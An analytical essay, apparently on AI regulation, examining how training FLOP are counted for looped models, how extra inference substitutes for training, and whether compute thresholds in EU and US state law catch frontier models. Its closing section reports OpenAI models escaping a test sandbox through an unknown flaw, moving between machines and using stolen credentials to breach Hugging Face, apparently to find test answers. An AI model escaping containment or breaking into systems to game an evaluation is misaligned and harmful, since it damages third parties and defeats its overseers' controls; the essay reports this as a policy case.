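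For a looped mixture-of-experts model, the shortcut can inflate the total by counting experts that a token never uses and deflate it by ignoring loops. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, of which 0.3 billion are active for each token. If a model of that shape ran all its active layers four times, the correct count would be 1.2 billion per token, and the shortcut's 1.3 billion would be close only because the two errors nearly cancel.

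Even if a provider counts the loops correctly, the total training compute may overstate what a dense looped model can do. By Schwethelm and colleagues' formula, the 30-billion-parameter model with eight loops would perform like an ordinary model with about 62 billion parameters. Training that ordinary model on the same data would take 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the looped model's total. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* finds that the benefit of adding loops levels off, so the formula may overestimate the equivalent model size at high loop counts. Both results come from much smaller models. If they hold at this scale, a provider slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP would have a reasonable case for rebutting the European presumption.

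### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn-3.5B is a useful test because Geiping and colleagues published its design and the speed of the machines used to train it. Of its 3.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion run once, 1.5 billion are in the loop and 0.5 billion form the token table. The developers trained it on 795 billion tokens. The model ran an average of 32 loops, and the backward pass covered only the last eight.

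The shortcut gives 6 × (3.5 × 10⁹) × (795 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of the European threshold for a general-purpose model.

For the full count, following McLeish and colleagues in leaving out the token table:

- The parameters covered by the backward pass come to 1.5 + 8 × 1.5 = 13.5 billion.
- The remaining 24 loops run forward only and account for 24 × 1.5 = 36 billion.
- Each token costs 6 × 13.5 + 2 × 36 = 153 billion FLOP.
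- Over 795 billion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The shortcut therefore puts Huginn below the 10²³ line, while the full count, about seven times larger, puts it above. Prairie and colleagues would also count the final step that turns the model's output back into token probabilities, but this adds about 2 percent.

Huginn's estimated training compute of 1.2 × 10²³ is close enough to the 10²³ threshold for two objections to matter. First, a 30 percent margin of error could lower the figure to 8.5 × 10²². Second, for a model without systemic risk, the legal definition covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and a provider could argue that the 24 forward-only loops contribute indirectly. Excluding them lowers Huginn's total to 6.4 × 10²². This argument seems weak, because the last eight loops start from the state that the first 24 produced, and the Commission's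 method counts the whole forward pass. But the guidelines do not discuss forward-only loops, which account for almost half of Huginn's compute. The argument isn't available for the 10²⁵ threshold, because that count includes more kinds of compute.

The hardware figures support the higher total. Geiping and colleagues report that 4,096 chips each ran at 52 to 64 trillion FLOP per second and together processed 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second. That works out to about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 1.7 × 10²³ for the whole run. Part of the excess over 1.2 × 10²³ comes from recomputing activations to save memory, which adds about 2 × 10²² FLOP that the Commission lets providers leave out. Attention, which the parameter rule ignores, explains some of the rest. According to the developers, training Huginn took about as much compute as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, which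 would be 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

This alone would not make Huginn a regulated product. The 10²³ figure is only indicative, and Huginn's developers describe the model as a proof of concept. The Commission removed research models by academic groups and non-profits from the examples it used to set the threshold because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

Ouro-1.4B, which loops all its layers, gives a clearer result. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, its developers used eight loops for the first 3 trillion training tokens and four for the remaining 4.7 trillion or so. The shortcut gives 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. If the backward pass covered every loop, the full count is

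6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (3 × 8 + 4.72 × 4) × 10¹² ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP,

which stays above the line even after subtracting 30 percent. One of the Commission's reference models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, has almost the same total. Ouro reached it with about a fifth of the data.

The developers reduced Ouro's loop count partway through training because eight loops proved unstable. Applying the released model's four loops to the whole run would give an estimate of 2.6 × 10²³, more than a quarter too low. A forecast that assumed eight loops throughout would have been 44 percent too high. A provider of a looped model should therefore redo its estimate when the training plan changes.

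### Records an auditor needs

An auditor checking a looped model's total would need records that the auditor of an ordinary model could do without:

- the number of parameters inside and outside the loop, including any layer that feeds the input back in, and only the active ones for a mixture-of-experts model;
- the number of tokens in each stage of training;
- the average loop count in each stage, taken from logs of the run;
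- how many loops the backward pass covered;
- whether the developer recomputed intermediate results to save memory;
- the type and number of chips, their hours of use, the number format and the measured speed.

Training logs are better evidence of the loop count than the planned setting. McLeish and colleagues gradually raised the average loop count during some of their training runs, which saved compute, so an estimate based on the final setting would be too high. Prairie and colleagues found that Huginn's code drew loop counts from a different distribution than the one its developers intended. This barely changed Huginn's average loop count, but a similar mismatch in another model might change its total compute.

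Erben and colleagues recommend that providers write out a formula for each phase of training and link it to the supporting documents. The AI Act already requires providers to keep technical documentation of the model's design, training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can request this documentation.

Hardware logs would reveal an undercount because the chips run the extra passes whether or not the provider reports them. The shortcut gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 30-billion-parameter model, which would take 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips about 25 days at 40 percent utilisation. With eight loops and a full backward pass, training would take the same chips about 20 weeks. An auditor who compared 20 weeks of use with the lower FLOP figure would calculate a utilisation of 7 percent, far below the usual 20 to 60 percent. For Huginn, the shortcut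 would imply a utilisation of about 3 percent.

The auditor should at least ask about loops when the two methods' estimates differ by more than a factor of two. Erben and colleagues report that the estimates normally agree within that range, and they suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That test would miss both versions of the 30-billion-parameter example, where the undercount is 5.7 times with a full backward pass and 3 times with the shortened one.

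The hardware method can repeat the shortcut's error. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP per token and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they take the FLOP per token from the shortcut, the utilisation comes out too low by the same factor as the shortcut's total. The two estimates then match exactly, but the match doesn't confirm either one. The auditor needs a speed measured on the chips or, failing that, a typical utilisation for similar hardware.

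The utilisation must also be a percentage of the same peak speed it is multiplied by. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn's training reached 41 to 51 percent of the 125 trillion FLOP per second that their software could achieve, which is 27 to 33 percent of the chip's nominal 192 trillion. A provider who multiplied the higher percentages by the nominal speed would overstate the training compute by about half.

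Logs cannot separate recomputation, which the provider may exclude, from the loops themselves, and they are hard to interpret when several jobs share a chip. They also come from the provider. Erben and colleagues propose checking them against cloud companies' records or energy use, but a developer that owns its data centres has no outside cloud company's records to check against.

### Loops added after training

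If the provider of the 30-billion-parameter model, trained with eight loops, runs it with 32 for its customers, each token takes 10 + 32 × 20 = 650 billion parameters' worth of computation instead of 170 billion. At two FLOP per parameter, the computation per token rises from 3.4 × 10¹¹ to 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP, about 3.8 times as much. The training total stays at 1.53 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the change would not appear in any training log.

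If the provider had trained the model with four loops, the total would be 8.1 × 10²⁴, however many loops the model runs in use. By the same arithmetic, Ouro-2.6B uses 2.6 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-4B, close to the 2.63 in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*.

Further training that adds loops to a model does count toward its training compute. McLeish and colleagues removed 6 of the 22 layers from TinyLlama, a small open model, and continued training the rest in looped form. A provider doing this to its own model would add the compute of the new run, including its loops, to the compute of the original run, including all the original layers. Using the smaller model's parameter count for the tokens of both runs would understate the total.

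A training FLOP threshold covers loops run during training if the developer counts every pass, but it doesn't cover loops added at deployment. Most models tested so far have not gained much from added loops, but a regulator relying on the training total would not notice one that did.

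## Measuring what extended reasoning adds to a deployed model

Longer reasoning adds nothing to the training total, just like loops that a provider adds after release, but it has improved models much more. Ord's example, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷, assumes a rate of exchange between inference and training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for it, counted in orders of magnitude:

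effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Ten thousand times the usual inference compute is four orders of magnitude more, which under the rule is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. The 10²⁴ FLOP model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The factor of 0.7 is a rough middle value of the 0.5 to 1 range found in earlier research. Ord expects developers to use very large multipliers first on a few important tasks, where even 100,000 times the usual compute may be affordable.

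The rule stops working once a model reaches its plateau. Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference, and he expects the biggest gains on tasks with checkable answers and tasks that take people a long time. He also notes that developers are raising the plateau quickly. o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But they are different models, so some of o3's advantage presumably came from training.

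The effects of training and inference are hard to separate in most published comparisons. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believe OpenAI built from GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77 percent. By their estimate, the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. But o1-high also writes much longer answers, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the longer answers.

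### Curves of equal capability

Jones measured the trade-off between training and inference in 2021, using programs that played the board game Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, replicated and extended that work as part of a broader study. They examined five techniques: changing the ratio of parameters to data, searching through possible moves in a game, pruning unneeded parameters, sampling many answers, and having a model write out its reasoning. Their conclusions depend on the kind of task:

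| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra compute per inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable steps | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

Training and inference compute can replace each other only within limits. On a chart with training compute on the vertical axis and inference compute on the horizontal axis, a curve joins all the combinations that reach the same score, say 70 percent. The curve slopes down in the middle, because a developer can train less and make up the difference with more inference. It flattens towards the right, because below some amount of training no amount of inference reaches the score. It becomes steep towards the left, because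 a model with very little inference per task gains little from further training. The curve therefore looks roughly like an L, and the exchange rate between training and inference compute applies only near the bend.

Villalobos and Atkinson found that the useful part of the trade-off curve between training and inference compute usually spans one or two orders of magnitude in each direction. For example, when DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode could submit only ten answers, drawing more samples saved about one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. After that, extra samples stopped helping because the system could not reliably pick out the good ones.

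If a computer can check every attempt, the limit is much further away. But the top estimate, six orders of magnitude of inference compute, is weak because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated their fitted curve over twice the range of their data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, success levelled off even with no limit on the number of attempts that could count.

The study also doesn't estimate how much training compute written reasoning can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson had little data on it and treated it as something a developer either uses or doesn't. Their estimate predates reasoning models and leaves out the technique that defines them.

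### Ruiloba Portilla's data

Ruiloba Portilla tested the exchange rate on more recent models in August 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that would be much less useful if inference could replace training.

The scores and token counts came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the training compute estimates came from Epoch AI. The main analysis covered GPQA Diamond, the AIME mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten highest scores in each band. Ruiloba Portilla then repeated the calculation for groups of models, first by training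 compute and then by half-year of release.

In every release period, scores rose with the number of tokens used and then levelled off or fell. In most periods, the run with the most tokens did not have the highest score. Newer models scored higher than older ones with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks their best score came at a larger token count. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend.

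Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, so a developer needed both more training and more inference to reach the top scores. This supports keeping a threshold based on training compute.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, which allows a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5.5 × 10²³ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninefold difference, and both are below the European threshold for systemic risk. Each model can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher across the benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller one. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools.

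The larger model generally gained more per token on harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but this comparison suggests the opposite. If a small model gains less from each token on hard tasks, extra tokens are a poor replacement for training on those tasks. The comparison covers only two models, and the slopes come from only the low and high settings, so neither reading is secure.

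### The stated rate and the example behind it

According to Ruiloba Portilla, saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. In the supporting example, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70 percent on GPQA Diamond using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so the example gives a rate of about 1.2. A rate of 1.4 would have required 2.8 million tokens. The "1.4" may have come from the factor of 14 by mistake.

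On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. The post's examples therefore give rates of 1.0 and 1.2.

Even the corrected figure is imprecise, because Ruiloba Portilla grouped models into bands half an order of magnitude wide. Two models from the bands labelled 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the same 14-fold difference in tokens could mean a rate anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3.

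Compute per token also differs between models. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. By that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third as many FLOP per token, so 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. The gap can be much smaller. The larger gpt-oss model has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller has 3.6 billion, so the larger uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token. Since Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens and Villalobos and Atkinson counted FLOP, the agreement between their rates is weaker evidence than the post suggests.

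### What the averages leave out

The top ten scores in each band come from different models, which differ in more than their token use, so the line between the 10,000-token and million-token averages doesn't show how any one model's score changes as it reasons for longer. A model may write many tokens because it is thorough or because it is stuck. If stuck models dominate the highest band, the average will level off even though a strong model with the same budget would have kept improving.

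Having few runs in a band has a similar effect. A band with 60 runs contributes only its ten best scores, while a band with eight contributes all eight, including the bad ones. Few models write extremely long answers, so this could explain part of the decline among the longest answers.

Release date also makes the advantage of training compute harder to measure. Models with larger training runs tend to be newer, so they also benefit from better data and methods. In a chart that groups models by training compute, all of these improvements appear to come from compute. Splitting the data by both release date and compute would help, but Ruiloba Portilla found too few public results to do so in detail. The compute figures for most closed models are also estimates, with errors large enough to change the exchange rate.

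The data also exclude repeated attempts, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest savings. On any test scored out of 100, a curve must flatten as models approach a perfect score, so that kind of plateau is little evidence of how much further the model could go on harder problems.

### What a 10²⁵ model would need

Suppose that a model at the Californian threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, solves a problem with 100,000 tokens, and that a 10²⁵ model with 100 billion active parameters has to match it. At two FLOP per parameter per token, the smaller model would need the following:

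| Orders of inference per order of training | Source of the rate | Multiplier | Tokens | FLOP for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Low end of Villalobos and Atkinson; long-document test | 10 | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1.2 | Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA figures | 14 | 1.4 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1.4 | Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate; Ord's rule (1 ÷ 0.7) | 25 | 2.5 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2.0 | High end of Villalobos and Atkinson | 100 | 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

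The table treats every rate as a multiplier on tokens, so the rows from Villalobos and Atkinson are approximate. Even the most compute-intensive answer uses only a five-millionth of the compute in a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A company with a few valuable problems could easily pay for it.

The cost is also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's main index falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a more cautious calculation. At those rates, falling prices would offset a 25-fold increase in cost within nine months to a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes the same objection to Ord's view that heavy inference will remain expensive.

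These multipliers apply only if the larger model's score is no higher than the 10²⁵ model's plateau. The larger model can also reason for longer, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data it stays ahead when it does. Extra inference can therefore bring a model below the Californian threshold up to the ordinary performance of a model above it, at least on some tasks, but the smaller model is less likely to match the larger one when both have the same large inference budget.

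### Agents on long tasks

Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus come mostly from tests with short questions. An AI agent can use far more tokens because it works through a task in many steps, running tools and reacting to the results. The 1.6 million tokens in the GPQA example covered the whole benchmark, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used to allow 2.5 million for a single cybersecurity task, although its figure includes the text the model reads as well as what it writes.

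In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests, run with the company Irregular, that used much larger budgets. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the agent can continue. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8 percent of the tasks, agents succeeded only with more than 10 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

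A low inference budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. A model with a 2-hour time horizon has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 2 hours. A European provider contesting the presumption of systemic risk could truthfully report either figure, since the Commission prescribes no inference budget.

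AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a person would need, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use rose with human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

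Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects that these results mix. An agent may use more compute because the task is larger, or because it applies more compute to a task of the same size. Only the second makes up for a weaker model in the way Ord's rule describes. When a budget of 30 million tokens lets an agent finish a 20-hour task, much of the increase in tokens may be needed just because the task is longer. For a regulator, the ability is real in either case, but a gain of the first kind does not show that a model with less training could have done the same.

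In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, work that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. That is a lot of inference for one task, but it costs very little compared with an engineer's wages, so the amount of inference mainly reflects the size of the job. Epoch AI warns that the original program may have been in the model's training data.

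### Where the plateau remains

Long runs may help more in cybersecurity than in most fields, because an agent can try an exploit and see at once whether it worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore applied the same approach in other fields. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each set-up. The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the largest one they tested. They treated a curve as flat if it rose by less than one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

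| Benchmark | Change in budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | At the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Most newer models still improving, the two oldest flat earlier |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | Mixed |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | All six still improving |
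| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | All six flat |

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench is weak evidence of a plateau because the budget rose by only a factor of 1.4. At that pace, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. The plateau on HealthBench is much clearer, since 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues caution that their simple set-up may have caused some of the flat curves, and that different tools or instructions might produce further gains.

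A higher step limit also raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long browser tasks, from 44.5 percent with 100 steps to 76.5 percent with 200. Even if every run that reached the limit had succeeded, the score would have been 86 percent. On the remaining 14 percent of tasks, the model failed for other reasons, such as collecting information but never producing the requested document.

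Performance still plateaus, but for agents this often happens only at budgets larger than those in common use. This is a problem for evaluators who report a model's score "at the plateau" because, as METR (2026) notes, that score is undefined if performance never levels off.

The agent studies cannot give an exchange rate because they compare newer models with older ones without sorting them by training compute. Newer models may use long runs better because their developers trained them to, and that training might add few FLOP. If so, a recent model below 10²⁵ FLOP could have much of the same skill. Ruiloba Portilla found that training compute helps at every budget, but there is no directly equivalent finding for tasks that take 50 million tokens.

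### One long run or several short ones

Agents may keep improving but do so inefficiently. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems with no known best answer, such as packing shapes into a small area or speeding up a piece of code. They compared each agent's progress with the simple alternative of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result.

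They measured progress in Elo, the chess rating system, where a side rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven. The simple alternative is to make independent attempts and keep the best one. If one set has ten times as many attempts as another, its best result has a ten in eleven chance of beating the other's. This method therefore gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task.

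The agents at first gained Elo faster than fresh attempts would have, because they learned from their mistakes during a session. Their gains later slowed, and although all four were still improving at 100 million tokens, each had fallen behind the rate of fresh attempts across all the problems combined. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and has trouble abandoning it. Four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 showed the same pattern.

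An operator can recover some of the loss by dividing the budget. On one packing problem, the agent's progress fell below the reference rate after 38 million tokens. Three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. (The paper's rule divides 100 by 38 and rounds down, which gives two sessions, but the paper reports three. Three was the best of the six numbers tested.)

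Skilled people did not slow down in the same way. In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, the leading contestants improved faster than the reference rate, and in the one contest with matching clock times, the top ten overtook both agents within days.

Other studies differ on whether to spend a compute budget on one long run or several shorter ones. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up AI software, compared one long run with two or four shorter ones using the same number of GPU-hours. The long run did better in nine of twelve comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent, but some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget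 was split. Testing in a single format can therefore understate one model's ability and not another's.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes what a very large budget can achieve on a single problem. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halved the effective key length of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had withstood two years of expert review. For the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger keys remained impractical to break.

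Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. They read the published research, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

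In a second project, the model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It wrote about a billion tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write that many, or 1/50,000 of the European threshold. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Mythos Preview, so the true figure may be several times higher or lower. The estimate also leaves out the compute used to process the text the model read.

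This work shows no sign of a plateau at a few thousand tokens per question. But it isn't an example of Ord's small model matching a large one, because Mythos Preview was among the most capable models of its time. Anthropic did not report running the same problem with a smaller model or with a tenth of the budget, so the contribution of the 60 hours can't be separated from that of the model's training. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. A weaker model might therefore manage similar work with enough attempts, but this is untested.

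HAWK also fits the kind of task for which Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest savings, because the model could run its attack and see that it worked. Checking was much slower for AES, where the full attack requires too much computation to run. Two researchers spent nearly a month confirming a result the model had found in a week.

The AES project nearly failed for a reason unrelated to compute. In the first runs, the model concluded that no better attack could be found and stopped. A researcher then told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need strong prompting, and it rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. An evaluator who accepted the first answer would have recorded no ability, however many tokens the test allowed.

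### Setting up a test

To measure what longer reasoning adds, an evaluator has to run the same model at several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the end of the curve from the scores at the largest budget and at half of it:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 40 percent with 25 million tokens and 43 percent with 50 million, the slope is 3 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Because the score is still rising, 43 percent is a lower limit on what the model can do, and the evaluator should raise the token cap or report the slope beside the score.

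The report should also state whether the model received feedback on its answers during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software indicated whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. A hacker testing an exploit gets this kind of feedback, but a user who asks a question without knowing the answer can't provide it.

An evaluator who wants an exchange rate between inference and training compute also needs reference models with known training compute, tested with the same budgets and tools. Ideally, these models would share a developer and release date, as the gpt-oss models do, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake differences in method for differences in training compute.

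The cost depends mainly on the length of the tasks. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average at its limit of 50 million tokens. Its suite in the study by McFadyen and colleagues had 71 tasks, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,600 per model. MirrorCode costs far more. Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600. Ninety runs at that price would cost $234,000.

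## Checking whether the thresholds catch the most capable models

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. California, New York and Illinois all use that figure to define a frontier model. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world without meeting any of the three states' definitions.

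The surprise is that models that advanced the frontier fell below the threshold. "Most" would mean little on its own, because a year's releases include small, cheap models that nobody would expect to exceed it. McCandlish did not give totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which frontier models fell below the threshold, or whether they used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 2 × 10²⁵. They may all be above the European threshold of 10²⁵, since Anthropic has itself proposed a threshold at that level, which would make little sense if its leading models fell below it.

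McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counted. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original training run, so a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning is a frontier model, but it would fall below the threshold if only pre-training were counted. If Anthropic used distillation, training some of these models on the answers of a much larger one, their totals are low partly because they exclude the larger model's training compute. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it did this.

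Anthropic had made a similar disclosure about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It told the business professor Ethan Mollick that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that the software developer Simon Willison reposted on his blog. At Heim and Koessler's rental price of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. According to McCandlish, most of the 2026 models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

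### Models on the wrong side of each line

A threshold can miss a capable model or catch a weak one. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation expects a fixed threshold to make both errors over time. It would miss new models that are as powerful as older ones but took less compute, and still flag the older, inefficient ones. Counting these errors requires a standard of capability. The state laws don't have one, but under the AI Act a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time.

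The check also requires compute totals, and most developers publish even less than Anthropic. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 as probably one of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 as possibly another. The estimate is one forum member's guess, but if Mythos 5 is among the largest models, the figure would have to be thirteen times too high for it to fall below 10²⁶ FLOP. The post also implies that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, was probably trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

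| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI's estimate | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Count from the published design | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | About 4 × 10²⁵ | Converted from the approximate cost | Probably | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10²⁶ | McCandlish | Undisclosed | No |
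| GPT-4o (2024) | About 2 × 10²⁶ | Forum estimate | Probably | Possibly |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | About 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Forum estimate | Almost certainly | Probably |

The Californian threshold misses some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 and, if the forum estimate is right, catches GPT-4o, which is two years older and much weaker. In the data that Ruiloba Portilla collected, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, reached 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 48 percent. Unlike GPT-4o, those models reasoned at length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. It does show that training compute can be a poor guide to which model is more capable when the models come from different years.

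Total training compute can also be a misleading guide to which of one company's models is more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year and was less capable on most tests. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller base model.

The European threshold has a different weakness. It catches many models that no longer lead, although the table shows no leading model below 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest model now takes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a model just over the threshold is presumed to match the capabilities of one trained with 130 times as much compute. The AI Act lets the provider rebut that presumption, so if it is wrong, the provider has to notify the Commission and argue its case.

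Missing a capable model matters less when its developer has another model above the threshold, because one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under SB 53. If Mythos 5 is anywhere near the forum estimate, Anthropic qualifies, and its revenue makes it subject to the full set of duties. But several of these duties apply model by model. Anthropic has to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents that involve one. For a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold, SB 53 only encourages incident reports.

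### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models ran in an isolated environment that could connect to the outside only through a service for fetching software libraries. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

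OpenAI had no duty to report this breach under SB 53. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The official was referring to the legal definition of a critical safety incident. McCandlish has relayed a claim about a different threshold, that the 10²⁶ compute threshold kept incidents such as this one out of scope.

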